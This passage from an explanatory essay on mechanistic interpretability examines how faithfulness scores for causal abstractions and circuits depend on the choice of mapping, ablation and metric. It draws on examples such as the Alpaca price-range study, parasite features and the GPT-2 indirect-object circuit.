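| 1 if within 0.5, otherwise 0 | Mean | 80 per cent |

Geiger and colleagues argue for this flexibility because safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation on some inputs, while perfect faithfulness matters less on others. But a faithfulness score means little unless it is reported with all three choices.

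In one of their examples, a detailed model adds any two whole numbers and a coarse model adds only multiples of ten, so the mapping rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 12 + 13, the coarse model correctly predicts 20, because the true answer, 25, rounds down to 20. For 17 + 18 it also predicts 20, but the true answer is 35, which rounds down to 30. The average error of 4.5 is misleading because the error is always either 0 or 10. It is 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens 45 per cent of the time, and 0 otherwise. Someone who knew this would trust the coarse model completely when the last digits add up to less than ten, and not at all in the other cases.

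### How errors combine along a chain

Geiger and colleagues note that if the steps from network to circuit and from circuit to algorithm are both exact, the combined step from network to algorithm is also exact. If the steps are approximate, we need to know how large the combined error can get.

In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) argue that a good measure of error should be compositional, meaning that the errors of the individual steps limit the error of the whole chain. They use category theory to construct a framework in which this holds. Distances on a map have a similar property, since the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route from A to B plus the route from B to C. The same reasoning applies to explanations as long as the second mapping does not magnify the errors of the first and the interventions tested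 in the second step include those that the first step produces.

Scores with a pass mark do not behave this well. An intermediate model between the leaky adder and the algorithm could have neurons *g*₁ = *x* + *y* + 0.05*z* and *g*₂ = 0.95*z*. It would leak half as much as the target.

| Step | Mean error | Worst error | Within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to intermediate model | 0.165 | 0.45 | 100% |
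| Intermediate model to algorithm | 0.165 | 0.45 | 100% |
| Target to algorithm | 0.33 | 0.9 | 80% |

The mean and worst errors add up exactly here because both steps err in the same direction. But the combination does not have a perfect pass rate, even though each step does. So if one paper reports a faithful circuit for a network and another reports a faithful algorithm for that circuit, the two results may not show that the algorithm is faithful to the network unless both papers report actual distances.

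### Looking for the variable at an angle

So far the mapping has matched *S* with a single neuron. Matching *S* with a combination of both neurons removes the adder's error. Let *u* = *h*₁ − *h*₂/9, which equals *x* + *y* exactly because *h*₂/9 is the tenth of *z* that leaked, and let *v* = *h*₂/0.9, which equals *z*. The pair (*u*, *v*) contains the same information as (*h*₁, *h*₂) in different coordinates. Repeating the swap now means setting *u* to 9 and keeping *v* at 3. The neurons then hold 9.3 and 2.7, and the output is 12.

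The gap has gone, although the network and the algorithm are unchanged. In one sense the network does compute *x* + *y*, since the sum is there and changing it has the right effect. But if *h*₁ also fed another part of a larger network, that part would receive 3.3 rather than 3, and an explanation in terms of *u* would hide the contamination.

Trained networks commonly spread a variable across several neurons, so researchers usually search for the coordinates instead of guessing them. The standard method is *distributed alignment search*. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, the method rotates the hidden states of the base and source runs into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, rotates back, and lets the network finish. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, with the network and the algorithm held fixed, until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's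 predictions.

A rotation is a fairly strict mapping because it keeps the axes at right angles. In the coordinates that repaired the adder, changing *u* and changing *v* move the hidden state in directions about 84 degrees apart, so no rotation removes the error completely. A rotation that picks out *x* + *y* without any *z* passes on only 88 per cent of the intended change, so the swap above gives about 11.3 instead of 12. A slightly freer mapping would give a perfect match. How much freedom to allow became the central dispute once researchers applied the method to language models.

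### Alpaca and the price range

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the search to Alpaca, a language model that Stanford researchers had made by training a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. Each prompt contained an instruction to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as 2.00 and 3.00 dollars, followed by a price. Alpaca got about 85 per cent of these questions right without extra training.

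Several short algorithms solve the task. Wu and colleagues tried four:

- *Left boundary*: check whether the price is above the lower limit, store the result, and then deal with the upper limit.
- *Left and right boundary*: check each limit separately, store both results, and say yes if the price passes both.
- *Midpoint distance*: work out how far the price lies from the middle of the range, and compare that with half the width of the range.
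- *Bracket identity*: store the range as a single item and check the price against it.

Their version of the search, Boundless DAS, learned both the rotation and how many of the new coordinates to swap, a number that researchers had to choose in earlier versions. They ran it at many layers and token positions. The best interchange accuracy was roughly 90 per cent for the left boundary and 86 per cent for both boundaries, compared with about 70 per cent for each of the other two candidates. Guessing gives 50 per cent. They concluded that Alpaca solves the task with two yes-or-no variables, one for each boundary.

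Wu and colleagues ran controls to test whether the learned rotation was specific to the training prompts. They applied it to price ranges not used in training, put irrelevant text before the instruction, and changed the wording of the answers the prompt asked for. The alignment largely held under these changes.

This was good evidence that some algorithms fit Alpaca better than others, and the controls tested more than a held-out sample of the same prompts would have. The margin between 90 and 70 per cent is harder to interpret. Each algorithm has its own variables, so each is tested on different swaps with different right answers, and some may be easier than others. A swap that should leave the answer unchanged also counts as a success when the mapping moves nothing. The scores are also the best of many locations, and the highest was slightly above Alpaca's accuracy on the task. Swaps are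 not ordinary questions, so that comparison is loose, but it leaves open whether some of the ability to do the task came from the learned mapping rather than from Alpaca.

The study's claim about a language model is now mainly of historical interest, since Alpaca was small even in 2023, but its method is still in use. HyperDAS (2025) uses a second network to choose where to look for a variable, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* proposes a way to diagnose and improve an abstraction that fits poorly. With either change, researchers still have to think of the candidate algorithms beforehand. If Alpaca used a fifth method that resembled the boundary checks on most prompts, the search could give the boundary checks a high score without revealing the fifth method.

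### A mapping that fits almost anything

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the mapping to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit. They prove that any algorithm for a task can then count as an abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another. This is true of text, since every text is a finite string.
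- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The result covers interventions whose values come from real inputs, which are the ones that researchers use in practice.

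The proof builds the mapping layer by layer. Since no two inputs share a hidden state, each state identifies its input. The mapping can therefore recover the input from the state, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and put it in the coordinate reserved for that variable. The spare coordinates keep the remaining information. After a swap, the mapping converts the altered coordinates back into activations by choosing a hidden state from which the network produces the output that the algorithm predicts. The mapping thus computes the algorithm's variables itself, and the network only provides a distinct state for each input and produces an output from the state the mapping chooses.

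The leaky adder breaks the assumption that different inputs give different hidden states. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give *h*₁ = 3.3 and *h*₂ = 2.7. Those numbers don't determine whether *y* is 2 or 1, so no mapping can make the adder look as if it computed *y* + *z* first. Larger networks are less likely to rule out a misleading mapping in this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, an untrained transformer (the usual architecture of language models) almost surely gives different inputs different hidden states. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be too narrow for some tokens ever to be the most probable, but this seems to be rare in practice.

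A proof that a mapping exists does not show that anyone would find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. Their flexible mappings were reversible neural networks, which can bend the space of hidden states as well as rotate it. They first tested a three-layer network trained on a version of the equality task that used lists of numbers in place of shapes. When the mapping was a rotation, the algorithms that check equalities fitted the early layers better than the third. Earlier work had found the same pattern, which seemed to show where the network kept its variables. With the flexible mapping, the pattern vanished because the fit was nearly perfect at every layer. With some flexible mappings, an algorithm even matched an untrained network with random weights on more than 80 per cent of swaps. The mapping in the main comparison had ten layers, while the network it was supposed to explain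 had three.

They then tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two larger of the four models learned the task, but the flexible mapping aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and perfectly with untrained ones. The largest model began to answer correctly only after about 3,000 training steps, yet a mapping with eight layers scored close to 100 per cent throughout training.

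The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but these results also cover a network that doesn't. An untrained model has no method for finding the recipient of a mango, so its perfect score can't be evidence of one, and the mapping itself must have learned the task.

Learned mappings have limits that the theorem does not, though. In the equality task, one algorithm copied the first item into its internal variable, and even the flexible mapping scored about 50 per cent on it. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the mapping's limited capacity, since the hidden states did seem to contain the item. In the language task, interchange accuracy was low for names that had not appeared in training. The mapping had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read the variable.

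### How much freedom to allow

One reply to that failure on unseen names is to test every mapping on inputs that differ from its training data in ways that matter. An ordinary held-out sample is not enough, because the flexible mappings passed that test. On this point, the Alpaca result is stronger than the results on untrained Pythia models, because the Alpaca study varied the price ranges and the instructions. But a test on new inputs can only rule out shortcuts that fail on those inputs. For example, new names expose a mapping that memorised names, but might not expose one that learned the sentence pattern from the training examples.

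The more direct reply is to restrict the mapping. In the Pythia experiments, rotations fitted well only once the model had learned the task, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour linear mappings, but they could not find an argument to support the intuition. They also found that even a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so restricted mappings may also learn a little of the task. They recommend using linear mappings when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly, and otherwise weighing the mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

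The dispute over whether networks store variables linearly is partly about what "linear" means. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and treat it as a problem for the linear view. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes such representations as linear but multidimensional, and reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. A circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can find. The rotation would struggle only if the algorithm needed the angle as a separate coordinate.

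A representation can also appear non-linear because researchers are looking for the wrong variable. Researchers who trained a small model on the board game Othello first concluded that it represented the board non-linearly. Later work described each square as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, and found a linear representation. A flexible mapping would have hidden the difference between these descriptions, because it could have converted one into the other.

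*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar difficulty from the user's side. It defines a function as interpretable to a person if translating its inputs into human terms and reasoning from there gives the same result as running the function and translating its output. By this definition, every function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a suitable way of reasoning. The paper therefore restricts the meaning of the translation, though not its form, by allowing a term to be translated only into another that applies to the same objects. "Red" can become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum", which means "one". This works well when people already know which objects a term applies to, but with hidden states that is usually what they are trying to find out.

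Several works from 2026 suggest that restricting the shape of the map doesn't guarantee a unique match either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that aren't allowed to magnify their inputs, but notes that the mapping between a given network and a given algorithm is generally not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points to one reason. If an algorithm is an abstraction of a network, it is also an abstraction of the same network described in any other reversible coordinates. Agreement between the network and the algorithm after matched interventions therefore can't show on its own which neurons or directions hold a variable.

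Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, go further and argue that linear mappings can find variables that the network does not use. In their thought experiment, a language model makes its verbs agree with their subjects, writing "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". Some direction in its hidden states controls the number of the verb. They then add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but that no other part of the model uses, so the model behaves exactly as before. A mapping can still pick a direction halfway between the unused neuron and the direction that controls the verb, and treat it as one variable.

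In an invented example, the gender neuron is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and the verb coordinate is −0.4 for both, where a negative value gives "is" and a positive one gives "are". The two states differ only in gender, by 2. Swapping the diagonal coordinate from "the woman" into "the man" raises both the gender neuron and the verb coordinate by half of that difference, so the verb coordinate goes from −0.4 to 0.6 and the model writes "are". This makes it look as if the model used the subject's gender to choose the number of the verb, although the gender neuron doesn't influence anything.

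Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a *parasite feature*. It combines two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that steers the output. They report that distributed alignment search found parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly less constrained than rotations. They conclude that a match under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

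Makelov and colleagues raised a related worry in 2024, when they showed that a swap can change a model's behaviour through a dormant direction, one that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Defenders of the method replied that using such a direction is not necessarily a mistake. That reply is less persuasive for parasite features, because the model normally uses the steering direction, and the mapping attaches it to a different concept.

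A careful study would reject the algorithm invented for the gender example just by comparing outputs, because without any intervention the model writes "is" after "the woman" while the algorithm predicts "are". Algorithms that get the ordinary outputs right and only the steps wrong, like the proxy for the leaky adder, are harder to reject. The adder also shows a drawback of banning the freer mappings. Slanted coordinates recovered its exact sum, so allowing only rotations would have created a gap that was due to the restriction itself.

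Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the mapping before they train the network. The Stanford AI Lab describes a method for this, interchange intervention training, in which developers choose the neurons that should hold each variable and train the network to give the right outputs both on ordinary inputs and after swaps. Nobody has to search for a mapping afterwards, so there is no risk that a flexible search will invent one. The method doesn't help people who want to understand an existing model as it is.

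For existing models, the remaining option is to measure how well the search does when there is nothing to find. Researchers faced the same problem with *probes*, small classifiers that learn to read a variable from hidden states. One of their solutions was to train the probe on arbitrary labels too and see how well it memorised them. Arora and colleagues applied this kind of control to causal abstraction in 2024. Another control is to run the search on an untrained copy of the model, which would have exposed the flexible mappings for Pythia. It would probably miss a parasite feature, because an untrained model has no direction that reliably steers the verb. A better control for that case is to test an algorithm known to be false of the trained model. If "gender decides the verb" fits almost as well as "number decides the verb", the high score for the second is weak evidence that the model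 works that way.

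## A circuit in GPT-2 whose score depends on the test

Testing a circuit avoids the search for a mapping, which is a major difficulty in testing algorithms. But researchers still have to choose what replaces the parts they remove and how to score the result, and both choices strongly affect the score.

The best-known case is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed the circuit to explain how the model finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Later researchers have tested this circuit more than any other in a language model.

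### How GPT-2 picks the name

The right completion is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences. A short algorithm could do this task by finding the names, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the one that is left.

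The circuit consists of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Wang and colleagues selected 26 of these 144 heads and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous Token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
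| Induction | Pass on the same position by another route, using the output of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | Take this information to the end of the sentence and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | Copy the name if someone has removed the Name Movers |

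The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output with *path patching*. This method takes a head's activation from a run with three unrelated names and feeds it only to a chosen later component. The effect on the answer shows how much that path matters. They then tested the proposed roles separately. For example, they simulated the output of a Name Mover Head that attended fully to a given name. In more than 95 per cent of cases, that name was among the five tokens the output most favoured, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

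Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that removing all three Name Mover Heads at once reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5 per cent, because other heads, the Backup Name Movers, took over. Ablation can change how the remaining parts behave, so a test that removes a head may measure a mechanism that the intact model hardly uses.

### Where the 87 per cent came from

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit by its *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. A language model computes a logit for every token, and a difference of *d* makes one token e^*d* times as probable as the other. The full model's average difference was 3.56. At that value, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

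To run the circuit on its own, they ablated all the other heads, and the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit does not use them. They replaced each ablated activation with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This average keeps what the sentences have in common, including the information that a name should come next, but removes the information about which name. The circuit's logit difference was 87 per cent of the full model's, a gap of 0.46.

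That figure is for the heads plus all the model's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which Wang and colleagues left running. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads did better on the same score, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because of another test, which they called completeness (not the transplant score of that name in the XOR series). This test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks that the two still perform alike. The larger circuit passed when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time, and the simpler one did not. But both failed badly when they searched for the most damaging set of heads to remove. The gap between the larger circuit and the full model reached 3.09,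 most of the model's original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model picks the name that occurs only once, mentioning Mary a second time should make it more likely to pick the wrong name. When they inserted sentences like "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. Still, the result supports the idea that the model detects duplicates, without relying on ablation.

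### How a circuit can recover more than 100 per cent

Later researchers usually report the *logit difference recovered*, which is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. A circuit can score above 100 per cent, although the name suggests that this is the maximum.

In an invented example, the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 13 and "John" a logit of 12. One head outside the circuit lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1, as a Negative Name Mover would. Without that head, the logits are 14 and 12, so the circuit's logit difference is 2, or 200 per cent of the full model's. The surplus is an error, because the circuit omits a head that reduces the difference in the full model.

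Adding a second prompt shows what averaging does.

| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Second prompt | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average difference | 3 | 3 | 100% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the differences before dividing, which gives 100 per cent here. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 140 per cent. Neither figure shows that the circuit is wrong by one logit on both prompts. When percentages are averaged, prompts on which the model gives the right name only a slightly higher logit can also dominate the average. If the full model's difference were 0.01 and the circuit's were 1.01, the same error of one logit would give a score of 10,100 per cent.

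### The same circuit under other tests

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two used the same method. They then reran the evaluation of the GPT-2 circuit, and the table shows how the score changed when they varied each part of the original test.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Take the replacement activations from a single other prompt, not an average | Lower, but not significantly so for connections |
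| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement activations | Higher |
| Average the percentages, not the differences | Much higher |
| Use only prompts that name the giver first ("When John and Mary went ...") | Higher than for the opposite order |

The change from heads to connections matters most, because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections. Ablating a head changes what every later part of the model receives from it, while ablating a connection changes what only one later part receives. When a test ablates only the heads outside the circuit, the heads inside it can still pass information through connections that the circuit leaves out. The test that ablates connections at the specified token positions is therefore the closest to the actual hypothesis. Miller and colleagues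 found that its median score was well over 100 per cent, which they called concerning, and that some variants of the test produced scores below zero, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

The scores can be above or below 100 per cent, so a lower score is not always worse. A fall from 140 to 110 per cent brings the circuit closer to the model, while a fall from 87 to 60 per cent takes it further away.

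The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. In the terms used so far, the spread across prompts is an observation gap, while the shifts between types of ablation are evaluation gaps.

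They found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model. Its score fell sharply when the test included the circuit's components only at their specified token positions, which suggests that other positions contribute substantially to the task.

The other circuit, in a model from the Pythia family, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. It never named the right sport when activations from a single other prompt replaced those outside the circuit, but it did much better when average activations replaced them. The single prompt was always about an athlete from a different sport, so its activations added evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. This is probably less of a problem in the GPT-2 test, because its replacement prompts contain unrelated names and favour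 neither of the two names being compared.

Wang and colleagues had rejected zero ablation because it gave noisy results, and Miller and colleagues did not use it to score the GPT-2 circuit. They examined zero ablation in a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program. The program reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One connection in this transformer carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every string. Replacing its activation with zeros destroys the position information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation. It does not count when the test uses an activation from another string, because that replacement has no effect.

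Earlier researchers had tested three methods for finding circuits automatically, using the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer. The methods seemed to make mistakes, but they had searched by using activations from other inputs instead of zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the correct answer, and made all three methods search over connections, each method found the circuit perfectly, so the apparent mistakes had come from the evaluation.

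### Comparing the circuit with random ones

A score of 87 per cent is hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary part of the model would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, provided such comparisons along with three strict tests of what an ideal circuit should do:

- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. The researchers allowed the circuit to win between 40 and 60 per cent of the time.
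- *Independence.* Once someone removes the circuit, the performance of the rest should have nothing to do with the full model's performance.
- *Minimality.* Every connection in the circuit should matter more than connections added to it at random.

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. The two that came from hand-written programs behaved as expected. A circuit that continues repeated sequences in a small two-layer model passed independence and minimality but failed equivalence. The GPT-2 circuit failed all three tests, as did another GPT-2 circuit that completes a year in phrases like "from the year 1289 to the year 12". The result for the Python circuit is unclear. The main results list it as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections stood out from random ones.

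The GPT-2 circuit outperformed the full model on 24 per cent of prompts. This was the best result among the four circuits from trained models, but well below 40 per cent. Shi and colleagues could also remove about a fifth of the circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness.

The equivalence test measures how often a circuit beats the model, but not by how much. A circuit that always fell short of the model by a thousandth of a logit would fail despite being an excellent approximation. The invented circuit that recovered 80 and 200 per cent would score perfectly, since it loses to the model once and beats it once. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests unless there is enough evidence against it, so a small sample makes them easier to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often bad circuits pass for this reason.

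The GPT-2 circuit did much better in the comparison with random circuits, where it was significantly more faithful than those containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. Wang and colleagues had clearly found parts of the model that matter for the task, although the circuit is not an exact account of how the model does it.

One of these comparisons again depended on the ablation. Shi and colleagues found that removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the circuit when they replaced activations with those from other prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. A likely reason is that replacing every activation produces an ordinary run on the other prompt, which favours neither name, whereas replacing only the circuit's activations produces a mixture that may favour the wrong one.

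### Fixing the test in advance

If every study makes its own choices, nobody can compare the results. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, deal with this by making the choices once for everyone. Each prompt comes with a fixed counterpart that supplies the replacement activations, and the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a model *N* is

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

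where *m* is a logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Subtracting *m*(∅) prevents a circuit from getting credit for whatever survives when nothing is left of it. If the full model scores 5, the circuit 4 and the fully ablated model 1, the circuit recovers 3 of the 4 units at stake. That is 75 per cent, compared with 80 per cent by simple division.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two aims. Some want to find the parts that help a model do a task, while others want every part that affects its performance, including those that make it worse. The benchmark therefore has two scores, both calculated from a curve that plots *f* for circuits of ten sizes, from a thousandth of the model's connections to all of them. The first score is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The second is the area between the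 curve and the line *f* = 1, where zero is best. A circuit that recovers 200 per cent raises the first score but counts as an error in the second.

This makes the comparison between methods fair, but it cannot show that the right counterparts were chosen. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the counterpart largely defines the task. For example, if the counterpart replaces a name with a random one, the model's task becomes ranking the right name above a random one, which is different from producing the right name.

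### Chance, and salmon

Even with a fixed test, a different sample of prompts can lead to a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains that a discovery method estimates each component's importance on a sample of prompts, averages the estimates, and applies a rule, such as a threshold, to decide which components to keep. The circuit therefore depends on the sample and the rule as well as the model. Suppose two connections have true importances of 0.11 and 0.09, and the threshold is 0.10. If the estimates can be off by 0.02, the method may keep either connection, both or neither. According to the paper, researchers seldom report how uncertain or stable their circuits are.

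*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known neuroscience study that served as a warning. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity. They had tested so many small regions that a few appeared active by chance, and the effect disappeared after a standard correction for the number of tests. The paper uses the name for explanations that look valid but don't reflect the computation. The perfect scores for algorithms in untrained Pythia models look like an example of this.

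But the paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem than the salmon study did, because the answers to many common questions are non-identifiable. Correcting for the number of tests would not fix that. The paper proposes that researchers treat claims about a model's workings as claims of statistical and causal inference. At a minimum, they would state what result they would expect if the explanation were false. The random circuits of Shi and colleagues partly meet this requirement. Comparing the GPT-2 circuit with them shows that it is better than an arbitrary part of the same model, but not whether the method that produced it would also find a convincing circuit in a model that cannot do the task.

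### What a guarantee can cover

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* addresses the part of the problem that more data can solve. A researcher first states the score, the inputs and the interventions. The method then gives a range for the average score that holds with 95 per cent confidence throughout the experiment, however often the researcher checks the results. An ordinary confidence interval does not allow this, because a researcher who keeps checking and stops when the results look good will get a result that looks better than it should. The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, and reweights the results so that they still describe the original distribution.

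After 102 tests on GPT-2, the method certified that a circuit of 13 heads recovers at least 90 per cent of the right behaviour on average. Certifying at least 95 per cent took 357 tests. A simpler statistical bound, which ignores how much the scores vary, needed 1,875 tests to establish the 90 per cent figure and could not establish the 95 per cent figure within 2,000.

A circuit of just three Name Mover Heads did almost as well, with an estimated recovery of 96 per cent, but this does not show that three heads perform the task on their own. The experiment copies activations from a run on the original prompt into a run on a corrupted one, and the Name Movers' activations in the original run already contain the results of the earlier heads' work. Wang and colleagues instead kept the original prompt and ablated the heads outside the circuit, so the circuit had to compute the answer. More precise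 measurement does not reduce this difference between the two tests.

The certified score also caps values at 100 per cent. Assuming that the corrupted run favours neither name, the circuit in the invented example would score 90 per cent, and the score would not show the overshoot on the second prompt.

An experiment on a network that recognizes handwritten digits shows the limit of the guarantee more directly. The explanation was a compressed version of the network, and the interventions swapped some of its hidden values between two images. When each value had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, fidelity was between 0.94 and 0.99 on all the scores used. When the chance was 50%, fidelity was 0.67 measured by the network's answers and 0.58 measured by a distance between probabilities, and the two confidence ranges did not overlap. More data would only make this disagreement clearer. The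 paper acknowledges that its method solves the problem of estimating a quantity but leaves open whether that quantity captures the mechanism.

### Does faithfulness have one right test?

Researchers who explain models by pointing to parts of the input have had the same argument about scores. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine explanations that give every input feature an importance score and explanations that select a few features. They prove that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

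An explanation can pass one test and fail another. In a made-up example, a model calls a review positive if it contains "wonderful" or "moving", and the review contains both. An explanation highlights "wonderful". It passes a test of sufficiency, because the prediction stays the same when only that word is kept. It fails a test of whether the model depends on the highlighted word, because the prediction also stays the same when "wonderful" is deleted and "moving" remains.

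To show where such criteria differ, Shanklin and colleagues write them all in one form, which they call the *faithfulness functional*. Slightly simplified, it is

Faith(*e*) = *A*[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν.

Here *e* is the explanation, and ν determines which comparisons to make, such as deleting the highlighted words. ℓ is the rule for what counts in the explanation's favour in each comparison, and *A* combines the results into one number. The functional covers only tests that change the input to a fixed model, but its three components also fit the GPT-2 circuit quite well. ν corresponds to the choice of zero, average or single-prompt ablation, ℓ to the score for each prompt, and *A* to the choice of dividing before or after averaging.

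Shanklin and colleagues then distinguish three reasons why two tests might disagree:

- People may have *rival concepts* of faithfulness. One person may require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, while another only requires that removing what it identifies lowers the model's score.
- People may share a concept but *specify* it differently, because the concept leaves something open.
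- People may agree on exactly what to measure but use *imperfect measurements* of it.

They argue that the criteria they studied disagree mostly because explanations usually leave their exact claim unstated, while every criterion checks whether a claim about the model's behaviour is accurate. Highlighting "wonderful", for example, could mean that the word was sufficient for the prediction or that it was necessary. Someone has to decide which before the explanation can be right or wrong.

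Once the purpose of an evaluation is clear, many of the choices that moved the GPT-2 score have one right answer. The score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the average activations, and it makes sense to use more than a handful because an average over so few is noisy. Other choices follow from how the circuit is defined. Miller and colleagues recommend testing connections if the circuit consists of connections, and testing particular token positions if it specifies them. The type of ablation can follow from the purpose. They suggest zero ablation for someone who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and average activations for someone who takes that for granted and asks only how the model chooses between names.

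Shanklin and colleagues test how far this goes with a case where the law states the purpose. Lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing these reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in their scores among factors such as missed payments. The notice's purpose is to tell applicants why they fell short, so the reference should be someone who only just qualified, not someone with an excellent record.

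The purpose does not determine how to treat factors that interact. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The bank's method splits the 4 equally, so each interacting factor gets 2, and a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But fixing either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either of the listed ones. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

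Ranking factors by what happens when the applicant fixes one of them would avoid this problem but create another. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter. The same thing happened with GPT-2, where removing the Name Mover Heads had little effect because the backup heads took over.

The case supports a weaker version of the reply. A purpose rules out many evaluations, often all but a few, but its aims may conflict, and then someone has to decide which matters more. An auditor who needs the GPT-2 circuit to be right about individual sentences can reject any score that lets errors on different prompts cancel out. But that purpose doesn't determine whether an error of one logit is tolerable when the model still picks the right name.

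## A readable replacement that may compute differently

A circuit consists of the model's own parts, which are often hard to read. A single neuron in a language model may respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers call this *superposition*. To get around it, they can train a second network with more readable units to imitate the model, and study that network instead. However, the second network may reach the same outputs by different steps.

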